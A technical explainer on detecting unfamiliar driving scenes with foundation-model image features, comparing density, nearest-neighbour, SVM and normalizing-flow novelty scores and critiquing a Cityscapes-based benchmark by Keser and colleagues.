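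With three components the calculation breaks down. An even split leaves each of them about 992 images. The covariance of $m$ images can show variation in at most $m - 1$ directions, here 991, so in at least 33 of the 1,024 directions the estimated variance is exactly zero. Such a matrix is singular, which means that it has no inverse, and the density formula then requires a division by zero. (The fitting algorithm can credit one image partly to several components, but in so many dimensions the shares usually end up very close to 0 or 1.)

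How soon this happens depends on the encoder:

| Features | Encoders with this many | Parameters per Gaussian | Most components before singularity, in an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 131,840 | 5 |
| 768 | DINO ViT-B, Grounding DINO | 296,064 | 3 |
| 1,024 | CLIP RN50x64, DINOv2 ViT-L | 525,824 | 2 |
| 1,536 | DINOv2 ViT-G | 1,181,952 | 1 |

Keser and colleagues choose the number of components with the Akaike information criterion, which picks the model with the lowest value of $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the data. The $2k$ term penalises complexity, so adding a component on 1,024 features lowers the criterion only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 525,000, or about 177 per image. However, no finite penalty is enough if a component has zero variance in some direction, because the likelihood can then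 rise without limit. The criterion also relies on an approximation for samples much larger than the number of parameters, and here the reverse is true.

The simplest repair is to add a small constant to every variance. The library scikit-learn adds $10^{-6}$ by default, which makes the matrix invertible but doesn't guarantee useful distances. In a direction where the estimated variance was zero, the standard deviation becomes 0.001. If a new, ordinary image deviates by 0.01 in that direction, this adds $(0.01/0.001)^2 = 100$ to its squared distance. The same deviation in 33 such directions adds 3,300, although the total squared distance of an ordinary image should be about 1,024. Setting the threshold on held-out images would compensate for the higher scores, but noise in these directions could still hide real novelty.

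Shrinkage is a more careful version of the same idea. It blends the estimated covariance with a round one that has the same average variance $\bar\sigma^2$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,\bar\sigma^2 I$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, no variance can fall below a tenth of the average. A larger $\lambda$ makes the score depend less on correlations between features, some of which are real.

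A diagonal covariance drops those patterns and keeps only the variance of each feature, which cuts a component to 2,048 parameters. In the earlier example with two correlated features, it would give $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ the same squared distance of 2.

Dimension reduction lowers the number of features instead. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the reference vectors vary most and keeps only those. With 64 directions, a full Gaussian has 2,144 parameters, and 2,975 images are enough to fit several such Gaussians. However, the discarded directions are the ones in which familiar images vary least, and a strange image may differ from familiar ones in exactly those directions. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they dropped feature directions.

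### Scores that need no fixed shape

Sun and colleagues avoid estimating a covariance at all. They sort the reference vectors by distance from the new image, so that $f_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest, and use the distance to that one as the novelty score:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(f) = \| f - f_{(k)} \|$$

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(f, f_{(k)})$, so this score is also based on cosine similarity. But it depends only on the nearest part of the reference set, so it works whether the set has two clusters or twenty. The midway image in the example is about 0.77 from the closest cluster centre, while an ordinary day image has many neighbours within about 0.1.

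The score also has an interpretation as a density. If the ball that reaches the $k$-th neighbour is small, reference images must be packed tightly there. Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which has $d - 1$ dimensions, so the estimate is

$$\hat p(f) = \frac{k}{n\,c\;S_{\text{kNN}}(f)^{\,d-1}}$$

where $c$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d-1$ dimensions.

$k$ sets how many similar reference images an input needs to count as familiar. With $k = 1$, a single unusual image in the reference set makes everything near it look normal. If the reference set contains only 20 tunnel images, $k = 50$ makes every tunnel look novel, because the fiftieth neighbour can't be a tunnel image. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for a reference set of 50,000 images and $k = 1{,}000$ for the 1.28 million of ImageNet. The same proportion for Cityscapes would give a $k$ of 2 or 3, small enough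 for individual unusual images to affect the score.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) also derives the threshold from the reference set, by measuring each reference vector's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and setting the threshold so that only the largest few per cent of these distances exceed it. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) computes nearest-neighbour distances for each location in an image instead of for the whole image.

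Sun and colleagues tested the Gaussian assumption and found that the feature vectors of their classifier's classes failed a standard test of normality. With CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance misclassified an average of 38% of unfamiliar images as familiar, compared with 29% for nearest neighbours. Its average was worse because it did very poorly on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. It did better than nearest neighbours on the other three, so the failed assumption doesn't always matter in practice. Both methods used a classifier trained on the familiar images, so the results may differ for a frozen foundation model.

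A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the familiar vectors instead of estimating how densely they lie. It first maps each vector to $\phi(f)$ in a space with more dimensions, then looks for a flat surface that separates the mapped vectors from the origin with as much room as possible:

$$\min_{w,\xi,\rho}\ \frac12\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i - \rho \qquad \text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\phi(f_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

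Here $w$ and $\rho$ define the surface, and $\xi_i$ is how far reference image $i$ falls on the wrong side of it. The parameter $\nu$ is the maximum share of reference images allowed on that side. The score is $S_{\text{SVM}}(f) = \rho - w\cdot\phi(f)$, which is positive beyond the surface.

Nobody has to compute $\phi$ itself, because the solution depends only on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. With the radial basis function kernel the score becomes

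$$S_{\text{SVM}}(f) = \rho - \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\|f - f_i\|^2}$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ are zero for most reference images when $\nu$ is small, and only the rest, the support vectors, need storing.

The result then depends strongly on $\gamma$, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance. In the day-and-dusk example, if both clusters have a weight of one half and $\gamma = 10$, the sum is 0.50 for an ordinary day image and 0.003 for the midway image, so the machine separates them easily. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the sums are 0.91 and 0.94, so the machine makes the same mistake as the mean and rates the midway image as more familiar.

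Keser and colleagues searched over several kernels, including radial ones with both of these values of $\gamma$, and kept the setting with the highest average familiarity score on the reference images. The scale of that score depends on the kernel and on $\nu$, so the highest average may not indicate the best fit.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow learns the shape of the familiar vectors instead of assuming one. It is a neural network $g$ that anyone can run backwards, trained to move the familiar vectors around until they look like a sample from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. The density of a new image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

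$$\log p(f) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(f) \mid 0, I) + \log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

The first term is high if the image lands near the centre of the Gaussian. The second corrects for how much $g$ stretches space. $J_g$ is the Jacobian, the table of how each output changes with each input, and its determinant is the factor by which $g$ expands volume around $f$. If $g$ doubles all distances along one direction, the same probability fills twice the space, so the density at $f$ is twice the density at $g(f)$.

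Computing the determinant for an arbitrary network with 1,024 inputs would be slow. Keser and colleagues use a design called Real-NVP, in which the determinant is nearly free. Each of its coupling layers splits the vector into halves $x_1$ and $x_2$, leaves the first as it is, and rescales and shifts the second by amounts that depend on the first:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2 \odot e^{s(x_1)} + t(x_1)$$

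The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $s$ and $t$ are the outputs of ordinary neural networks. Running the layer backwards is easy, because $x_1$ is still available to recompute them: $x_2 = (y_2 - t(y_1)) \odot e^{-s(y_1)}$. The first half does not depend on $x_2$, so the Jacobian is triangular and its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. On the log scale,

$$\log|\det J| = \sum_i s(x_1)_i$$

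If an image has only two features, $x = (0.5, 1)$, and the networks return $s = \ln 2$ and $t = -1$ for an input of 0.5, then $y_1 = 0.5$ and $y_2 = 1 \cdot 2 - 1 = 1$. The log-density of $(0.5, 1)$ under a standard Gaussian is $-\tfrac12(0.25 + 1) - \ln 2\pi \approx -2.46$. Adding $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ gives $\log p(x) \approx -1.77$.

One coupling layer changes only half of the features, so a flow stacks several layers and rearranges the features between them. Keser and colleagues tried 2, 4 and 6 layers. For 1,024 features, such flows have somewhere between 200,000 and 4 million weights, so the shortage of images is a problem for them too.

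Flows also can't fit every shape exactly. A flow can stretch and bend space but not tear it, and a standard Gaussian has only one peak. If the familiar vectors form two separate clusters, a thin bridge of density has to remain between them, and an image on that bridge gets a lower novelty score than it should.

### The cost of each score

For 2,975 reference images and 1,024 features, the scores need roughly this much arithmetic per image:

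| Score | Multiplications per image | Shape that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the mean | 1,000 | one compact group |
| Average similarity, image by image | 3 million | one compact group |
| Distance to the $k$-th neighbour | 3 million | any shape, if reference images cover it densely |
| One-class support vector machine, $\nu = 0.1$ | at least 0.3 million | any shape, at the scale set by $\gamma$ |
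| Mahalanobis distance | 1 million | one ellipsoid |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | 3 million | a few ellipsoids |
| Normalizing flow | 0.2 to 4 million | any shape in one connected piece |

Computing the score takes little computation compared with running the encoder, which performs billions of multiplications. Keser and colleagues measured the speed of their encoders on full-size Cityscapes images with a data-centre graphics card. CLIP's RN50x64 processed 31 images per second, or 32 milliseconds each, and the larger Grounding DINO encoder processed 16 per second.

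They rule out average similarity for real-time use because it compares the new image with every reference image. That seems too pessimistic, even without the shortcut through the mean. When Sun and colleagues searched all 1.28 million ImageNet vectors, each twice as long as the ones here, the total time per image rose from about 7 to 10 milliseconds. Searching 2,975 vectors should take far less time.

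### Why flows failed on pixels

Researchers first tried to detect novelty by fitting flows directly to images, without an encoder. A flow computes an exact density, which should be low for unfamiliar images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that unfamiliar images can instead have a higher density than familiar ones. They trained a flow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house number was about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

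Two other types of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained flows didn't change it. The volume term was much higher for house numbers, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because a flow whose volume term was the same for all images still assigned them higher likelihoods.

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they sit inside the region that CIFAR-10 occupies. In one dimension, for example, values drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 have an average log-density of $-1.42$ under that Gaussian. Values with the same mean but a variance of only 0.25 average $-1.04$, because they stay closer to the peak. Consistent with this, fading images towards grey raised their likelihood. Fog also reduces contrast, so a driving monitor that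 uses a flow on raw pixels might well rate a foggy street as more familiar than a clear one.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers to explain this failure. A layer produces a high likelihood when $s$ is large and the output is still close to zero. This is possible when the layer can predict the second half of the pixels from the first half, since the shift $t$ then cancels most of each value. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so predicting one from the next works on almost any picture. A flow trained only on images of clothing could also fill in the pixels of handwritten digits, because it had learned how pixels relate to their neighbours, which is much the same in both, and very little about what clothes look like. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood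 of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, later found across five flow designs that simpler images tend to fall in regions of high density.

This explains why pretrained features looked promising. An encoder's features reflect what the image shows, and the entries of a feature vector have no neighbours from which a layer could copy. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. When the familiar set was celebrity faces or house numbers, the flows separated it almost perfectly from the other datasets, but AUROC was only 0.73 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. The house numbers no longer scored as more familiar than CIFAR-10, but the scores of the two sets still overlapped a good deal. The argument about variance applies to features as much as to pixels, so a flow on features works only to the extent that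 the encoder places unfamiliar images outside the region of the familiar ones.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the same pair in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. Their encoder was a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 itself, which probably helped. Normalising the features raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.96. The type of flow mattered less than the encoder. Across 80 ImageNet classifiers, detection of unfamiliar textures was better when the feature vectors of each class formed tight clusters and worse when the vectors spread evenly over all directions. The spreading term in DINOv2's training, which helps keep two images distinct, might therefore make the density of its features harder to model.

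Longer training also made the monitor worse. AUROC was 0.96 after one pass through the training images and 0.84 after a thousand. As training continued, the flow assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. Training usually stops when the fit to held-out familiar images starts to deteriorate, but detection peaked well before that point, so Cook and colleagues stopped after one pass.

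Keser and colleagues trained flows for 100 or 200 passes and held back a fifth of the reference images to choose among them. Pass counts are not directly comparable between datasets, because 100 passes through the remaining 2,380 Cityscapes images involve 238,000 training examples, while one pass through ImageNet involves 1.28 million. However, repeating each Cityscapes image at least 100 times increases the risk of overfitting, and the flow that best fits the held-out familiar images may not be the best at detecting unfamiliar ones.

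## How well do these monitors detect unfamiliar scenes in tests?

Flows gave the best results in the benchmark by Keser and colleagues, although training them on fewer than 3,000 images, each used at least a hundred times, ought to make them fragile. The best monitor combined a flow with SwinB, the larger of two Grounding DINO encoders. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images, it missed 16% of the images with real hazards on the road and none of those with dense synthetic fog. Most of the other monitors did much worse. How much the good results mean depends on where the unfamiliar images came from, because a monitor can separate two sets of images by differences unrelated to hazards or fog.

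### Ninety-five monitors and twelve tests

Keser and colleagues tested eight encoders from CLIP, five from DINO, four from DINOv2 and two from Grounding DINO. They built 95 monitors by combining each encoder with each of five scores: average similarity, similarity to the mean, a one-class support vector machine, a Gaussian mixture and a flow.

In eight of the twelve tests, the reference set was the Cityscapes training images, and the familiar test images were the Cityscapes validation images. The other four tests used ACDC, which pairs each bad-weather image with a clear-weather image of the same place, so Keser and colleagues used some of the clear-weather images as the reference set and others as the familiar test images. They chose settings such as the kernel, the number of Gaussians and the size of the flow using only familiar images, so no single monitor was tuned to the shifts it had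 to detect.

The table shows image-level FPR95 for five of the monitors. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images a monitor misses when it flags 5% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | Grounding DINO SwinB, mixture | CLIP RN50x64, mixture | DINO ViT-B/8, flow | DINOv2 ViT-L/14, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found (real hazards) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
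| BRAVO, inpainted objects | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, light | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, dense | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| BRAVO, lens flare | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| BRAVO, raindrops on the lens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| ACDC fog | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| ACDC night | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
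| ACDC rain | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| ACDC snow | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Cityscapes has only 500 validation images, so each threshold depends on the 25 or so highest-scoring ones. Differences of a few hundredths between monitors therefore don't mean much.

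The results in the first column are impressive but not typical. With a flow, the median of the 19 encoders missed 51% of the Lost and Found images and 57% of those with inpainted objects. Even the best monitor missed more than a third of the images with light fog. It did about as badly on ACDC rain, where its 0.35 is the median for the 19 encoders with a flow, and all eight CLIP encoders did better. Those images mostly show the aftermath of rain, such as wet roads, rather than falling rain, as Keser and colleagues point out, and a wet street in daylight looks a lot like a dry one.

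A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar scenes. CLIP's RN50x64 with a mixture model had an AUROC of 0.94 on both Lost and Found and the inpainted objects, but it missed 23% of the first set and 53% of the second.

No score worked best for every encoder. On Lost and Found, the mixture had the lowest FPR95 for 11 of the 19 encoders, despite the shortage of images for estimating its covariances. The flow was clearly best only for the two Grounding DINO encoders, but there it made a large difference. When average similarity was used instead, one of them, SwinB, missed 47% of Lost and Found and 83% of the inpainted objects. For CLIP's RN50x64 on Lost and Found, the flow was worse than every simpler score, with an FPR95 of 0.37. The benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence for one pairing of encoder and score than for flows or foundation models in general.

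With a flow, each of the eight CLIP encoders missed between 3% and 9% of the ACDC images of real fog, while the DINO and DINOv2 encoders missed between 24% and 89%. This fits the difference in their training, since DINO and DINOv2 were trained on blurred and recoloured views and CLIP was not. But that difference can't be the whole explanation, because DINO ViT-B/8 had the same kind of training as DINOv2 and missed only 9% of the images with dense synthetic fog, while the best DINOv2 encoder with a flow missed 48%.

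### Fair comparisons with older methods

Keser and colleagues also ran seven established detection methods inside a DeepLabV3+ segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, using four of the test sets. These four include dense fog but not light fog or real bad weather. The table gives FPR95 for three of those methods and for four monitors whose encoders were trained differently.

| Method | Lost and Found | Inpainted objects | Dense synthetic fog | Raindrops on the lens |
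|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm, segmentation network | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Nearest neighbours, segmentation network | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Entropy, segmentation network | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, flow | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, flow | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.23 or 0.53 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet SwinB, flow | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

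(The published tables disagree about CLIP's ResNet-50 on fog. The comparison table has 0.53, but in the full results that number belongs to the support vector machine and the flow gets 0.23.)

GradNorm nearly matches the best monitor on synthetic fog and raindrops. It measures the gradient that would push the segmentation network's output towards an even spread over the classes, and treats a small gradient as a sign of novelty. It needs no second network, but it does need access to the segmentation network's internals, which Keser and colleagues reasonably say a carmaker may not have. On inpainted objects, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. The argument for adding a foundation model therefore depends on its results on objects, or on real weather, where nobody ran GradNorm in this benchmark.

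The other six methods scored so low that their results need careful interpretation. The energy score, which is computed from the class scores, had an AUROC of 0.49 or 0.50 on all four sets. These methods mostly come from image classification, where a picture has a single label. A segmentation network produces an output for each of about two million pixels, and combining those into a single number can hide the effect of an object such as a crate. The nearest-neighbour result is also hard to interpret because it uses the segmentation network's features. Keser and colleagues didn't include nearest neighbours among the five scores they tested on foundation models, so the low figure could be due to the features, the score or both.

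### Does more pretraining make a better monitor?

Keser and colleagues credit the advantage on novel objects to the foundation models' varied training objectives and broader data. This explanation can be checked by changing only the pretraining while holding the architecture and the score fixed, which the lower four rows of the table roughly do.

For ResNet-50 with a flow, training on CLIP's captioned images instead of ImageNet labels lowers the miss rate from 0.63 to 0.52 on Lost and Found and from 0.74 to 0.57 on inpainted objects. It doesn't help with raindrops, and on fog the better of CLIP's two published figures is about the same as ImageNet's. For SwinB, replacing ImageNet training with Grounding DINO's gives a much larger improvement and helps on all four sets.

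That is decent evidence that pretraining matters, but poor evidence that the amount of pretraining does. Grounding DINO trained on a few million images, drawn from detection collections such as COCO, Objects365 and OpenImages and from smaller sets that tie phrases to boxes. CLIP trained on 400 million images and DINOv2 on 142 million. If scale were the main cause, the ranking should be reversed. Learning to draw boxes around objects seems a more likely explanation, since it rewards features that encode where things are.

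The number of encoder layers used may also explain some of the gap between 0.53 and 0.02 on inpainted objects. Keser and colleagues join features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO's encoder, but they don't describe this step for any other model, so the ImageNet SwinB monitor may have used only the final layer.

The strongest evidence against scale is an ordinary ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet. With average similarity it missed 39% of the Lost and Found images. Fifteen of the 19 foundation encoders did worse with the same score, including CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is about the same size and missed 45%. Letting every foundation encoder use its best score instead helps, but nine of the 19 still do worse than 0.39. (This figure comes from a supplementary table whose mixture and support vector columns appear to be swapped. The column for average similarity looks unaffected.)

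DINO complicates the claim because it also learned from ImageNet, though without the labels. DINOv2 learned from about a hundred times as many images. The extra images, or other accompanying changes, seem to have helped it detect unfamiliar objects. With its best score, the best DINOv2 encoder missed 30% of Lost and Found, compared with 45% for DINO. However, DINOv2 did worse than DINO on lens flare and dense fog.

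All eight CLIP encoders used the same training images, so any differences between them must come from the network or its input. With average similarity, RN50 missed 49% of Lost and Found, while the much larger RN50x64 missed 24%. But RN50x64 takes larger images by default, 448 pixels across instead of 224, so a crate covers twice as many pixels in each direction. Among CLIP's transformers, the largest did not perform best.

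Even so, every foundation encoder except DINO's ResNet-50 did better, using its best score, than autoencoders trained only to reconstruct driving images. The autoencoders, which Keser and colleagues trained on Cityscapes, missed at least 56% of Lost and Found and at least 81% of the images with raindrops, whichever score they used. DINO's ResNet-50 missed at least 80% and 85%, respectively. All seven networks trained on ImageNet labels easily beat the autoencoders on raindrops, but only three did so on Lost and Found.

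### Is the monitor recognising the dataset?

Images in Cityscapes show part of the recording car's bonnet along the bottom edge. A monitor that only detected whether the bonnet was missing would perfectly separate these images from those taken by a car whose camera is mounted too high to capture it. The monitor would get an FPR95 of 0.00, but it couldn't detect unfamiliar scenes on the road because the car and camera stay the same there.

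The Indian Driving Dataset result is open to this kind of suspicion. DINOv2's ViT-L/14 with a flow missed 70% of images with dense fog and 88% of those with light fog, but none of the Indian images. Keser and colleagues explain the near-perfect results by saying that a shift in both objects and appearance takes an image further from the reference set. That's probably true, but part of the shift in appearance comes from the camera. Flagging a different camera is a correct detection of covariate shift, but it is little evidence that the monitor would notice a rickshaw in Frankfurt.

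Neural networks are good at telling which collection an image comes from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network to sort images from three large web collections by source. It was right on 84.7% of images it had not trained on, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. When they split a single collection at random and gave the parts different names, a network could learn to tell the parts apart only by memorising individual images, so the original network must have been using real differences between the collections.

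Their result with frozen features is the closest to a novelty monitor. They pretrained an encoder without labels for which collection each image came from, froze it and added a single linear layer, which identified the collection about 78% of the time. So an encoder can represent an image's origin without being trained to.

Liu and He left out city datasets such as Cityscapes because they wanted collections that would be hard to tell apart. Driving datasets should be much easier to tell apart. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) mentions earlier work that trained dataset classifiers on autonomous-vehicle images to measure the bias between collections. A classifier may also use differences that a person would not notice. According to *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), information outside the visible content can be enough for a classifier to succeed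 on a benchmark.

This doesn't prove that the monitors rely on a picture's origin. Liu and He's linear layer is a probe trained on labelled examples from every collection, but a novelty score has no such examples. Li and colleagues measured how much worse detection is without them, using four ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the best separation any score could achieve, then compared it with the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given unfamiliar set raised the distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, and for the two transformers this closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier.

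The same experiment shows why a good result is hard to interpret. A distance score measures how far features are from the reference features, but a large distance can build up along directions that encode the crate, the camera or the time of year, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Several facts weaken the objection. Cityscapes splits its images by city, so the familiar test images come from three cities that are absent from the reference images (Frankfurt, Lindau and Münster), and a monitor that flagged every new city would flag them too. The synthetic sets keep the streets and camera of Cityscapes. ACDC pairs its bad-weather images with clear-weather images taken at the same places, so the results of 0.08 on real fog and 0.04 on snow are among the most convincing in the benchmark. In a separate experiment, the best monitor's score tracked segmentation quality within the Indian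 images, so it can't reflect only which dataset an image came from.

The objection matters most for Lost and Found, the only test of real unknown objects in surroundings meant to match Cityscapes. Its hazards were placed deliberately, so its streets may be emptier than usual. The scores suggest that the scenes differ from Cityscapes in more than the hazards. With average similarity, 17 of the 19 encoders did better on Lost and Found than on the inpainted objects, some by a wide margin. DINOv2's largest encoder missed 30% of the real hazards and 73% of the inpainted ones. The gap would probably be smaller if the object were the only novelty in both sets, although differences in object size could also explain some of it.

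### Is it recognising the inpainting?

With a flow, Grounding DINO's SwinB reversed that pattern, missing 16% of the real hazards but only 2% of the inpainted ones. The same features gave 0.58 with a mixture and 0.83 with average similarity, so they already contained the information, but only the flow used it well.

A generative inpainting tool may leave traces such as a faint seam, an unusually smooth texture or lighting that doesn't match the street. Some tools compress and rebuild the whole picture, which can alter pixels far from the new object. These traces could shift the features slightly from their usual pattern in many directions at once. An average similarity would hardly change, but a flow that models how the features depend on one another might react strongly. If so, the 0.02 measures how well the monitor detects edited pictures.

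Alternatively, SwinB may encode the new object well because it was trained as a detector. It also has the best result on Lost and Found (0.16), where the hazards were not inpainted. If traces of editing were easy to detect, other encoders might also benefit, but the best CLIP encoder with a flow still missed 42% of the inpainted images, and the ImageNet SwinB missed 53%. Both explanations may be partly right, and distinguishing them would require a different kind of edited image.

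would take a different kind of edited image to tell them apart.

Results on synthetic weather also do not reliably predict results on real weather. DINO's ViT-B/8 with a flow missed 9% of images with dense synthetic fog and 35% with real fog, while CLIP's RN50x64 missed 21% and 4%. The difference for rain is even larger, with DINO missing none of the synthetic images and 58% of the real ones, but one set shows drops on the lens and the other shows wet streets.

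### Had the encoders already seen the test images?

If an encoder's pretraining data included the test images, a good result might reflect memorization. Keser and colleagues state that DINOv2's training data includes Cityscapes and ACDC, but that CLIP and Grounding DINO performed best. They therefore attribute the results to "architectural strengths rather than data memorization".

The reply works well for Grounding DINO, since none of its listed training sets is among the test sets. It also works for DINO, which was trained only on ImageNet and still detected every image with raindrops on the lens. The question remains open for CLIP, because OpenAI never published its training images. Keser and colleagues argue that driving datasets have pixel labels instead of captions and look unlike ordinary web pictures. But papers, blogs and project pages show sample images from these datasets, usually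 with text beside them, so CLIP may well have trained on a few of them.

DINOv2's mediocre results show that overlap isn't enough to make a good monitor, but overlap may still have helped or hurt its performance. Training on the reference images could pull their features into a tight group, which would make new images stand out. It could also teach the encoder to keep every street distinct, which would spread the features out.

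The architectural explanation is also hard to reconcile with the comparison against ImageNet. Both monitors in that comparison use the same SwinB architecture, so architecture can't explain the gap between them. Keser and colleagues attribute it to the broader pretraining.

Identical files appearing in both the training and test data are probably a minor issue. Objects365 and OpenImages contain many street scenes and hundreds of kinds of object, so Grounding DINO had very likely been trained on images of cones and boxes before it was tested on Lost and Found. This broad prior training is the reason for using a foundation model, but it means that detection of objects that are also new to the encoder remains largely untested.

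### Picking the winner after the race

The pairing of SwinB and a flow had the best test results of 95 combinations, and the main tables show only the two best encoders from each family. Choosing a winner by its test results tends to overstate how good it is. If all 95 monitors were equally good and each measured miss rate had an independent random error of about 0.03, the best one's miss rate would appear about 0.07 lower than it really is.

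Luck of that size can't explain the Grounding DINO family's 0.02 on inpainted objects, where the best encoder outside the family got 0.42. Luck matters more on Lost and Found, where the runner-up family got 0.23. The harder problem is that an engineer has to choose one monitor before knowing which shift will occur. The table shows results for four monitors that each came first or tied for first on some test.

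| Best or tied for best on | Monitor | Lost and Found | Inpainted objects | ACDC fog | ACDC rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainted objects | Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| ACDC rain | CLIP RN50x64, support vector machine | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| ACDC fog | CLIP ViT-L/14, mixture | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Raindrops on the lens | DINO ViT-B/8, flow | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.58 |

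Testing only on raindrops could have led an engineer to choose the DINO monitor, which misses most of the real hazards. SwinB with a flow performs most consistently well across the rows, which is a better reason to choose it than any single number. It also came first on light fog, lens flare and ACDC night. But it does no better than CLIP on real fog and does worse on rain. A fair estimate would use some of the shifts to choose the monitor and report its results only on the others.

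### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Most of the doubts above come down to what else changed along with the intended novelty, and fairly cheap experiments could address them:

- Score the clear-weather ACDC images against the Cityscapes reference set. They show ordinary European streets from a different camera. If the monitor flags them as readily as the Indian images, the result on Indian roads is mostly about the camera.
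- Photograph the same stretch of road with and without a hazard, minutes apart, and compare the two scores. This removes the street, the traffic and the camera as explanations for Lost and Found.
- Use the same inpainting tool to replace a car with another car, or a patch of asphalt with more asphalt. A monitor that responds to unknown objects should pass these pictures as familiar.
- Build the reference set from several cameras and countries, so that no single camera marks an image as familiar.
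- Try average brightness and contrast as novelty scores. Night is very easy to recognise from brightness, so the 0.02 on ACDC night is only impressive if such a simple score does clearly worse.

Testing the claim about scale requires a more expensive experiment that trains the same network on the same task with one million, ten million and a hundred million images, and feeds the monitor from the same layers at the same image size each time. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 can't isolate the effect of scale, because the models also differ in training task and architecture. Adding DINOv3, which is not among the 19 encoders, wouldn't solve this. It was trained on more images, has more parameters and uses a new loss for its patch features, so a better score would not show which of these had helped.

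## Can the features reveal a small unknown object in an ordinary scene?

A Cityscapes image is 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high. DINOv2 divides it into patches 14 pixels square, in 146 columns and 73 rows, for a total of 10,658. On an otherwise ordinary street, a crate 56 pixels wide and 56 high fills 16 of those patches, or 0.15% of the image, if it lines up with the grid.

### How far a crate can move the average

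Suppose a monitor describes the image by the average of its patch vectors, each scaled to length 1. Putting the crate on the road replaces 16 of these vectors. A vector of length 1 can change by at most 2, when it flips to the opposite direction, so the average moves by at most

$$\frac{16}{10{,}658}\cdot 2 \approx 0.003$$

If the average has a length of 0.5, the averages for the same street with and without the crate have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99998. A familiar bus that fills 5% of the image can move the average 33 times as far as the crate can. A Mahalanobis distance could still detect the crate if the crate moved the average in a direction in which familiar streets hardly vary, but the monitor would have to estimate that tiny variance from 2,975 images.

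Resizing the image to a height of 224 pixels makes the crate even harder to detect. The crate still fills the same share of the image but shrinks to about 12 pixels across, so the encoder receives about 150 pixels of it instead of 3,136.

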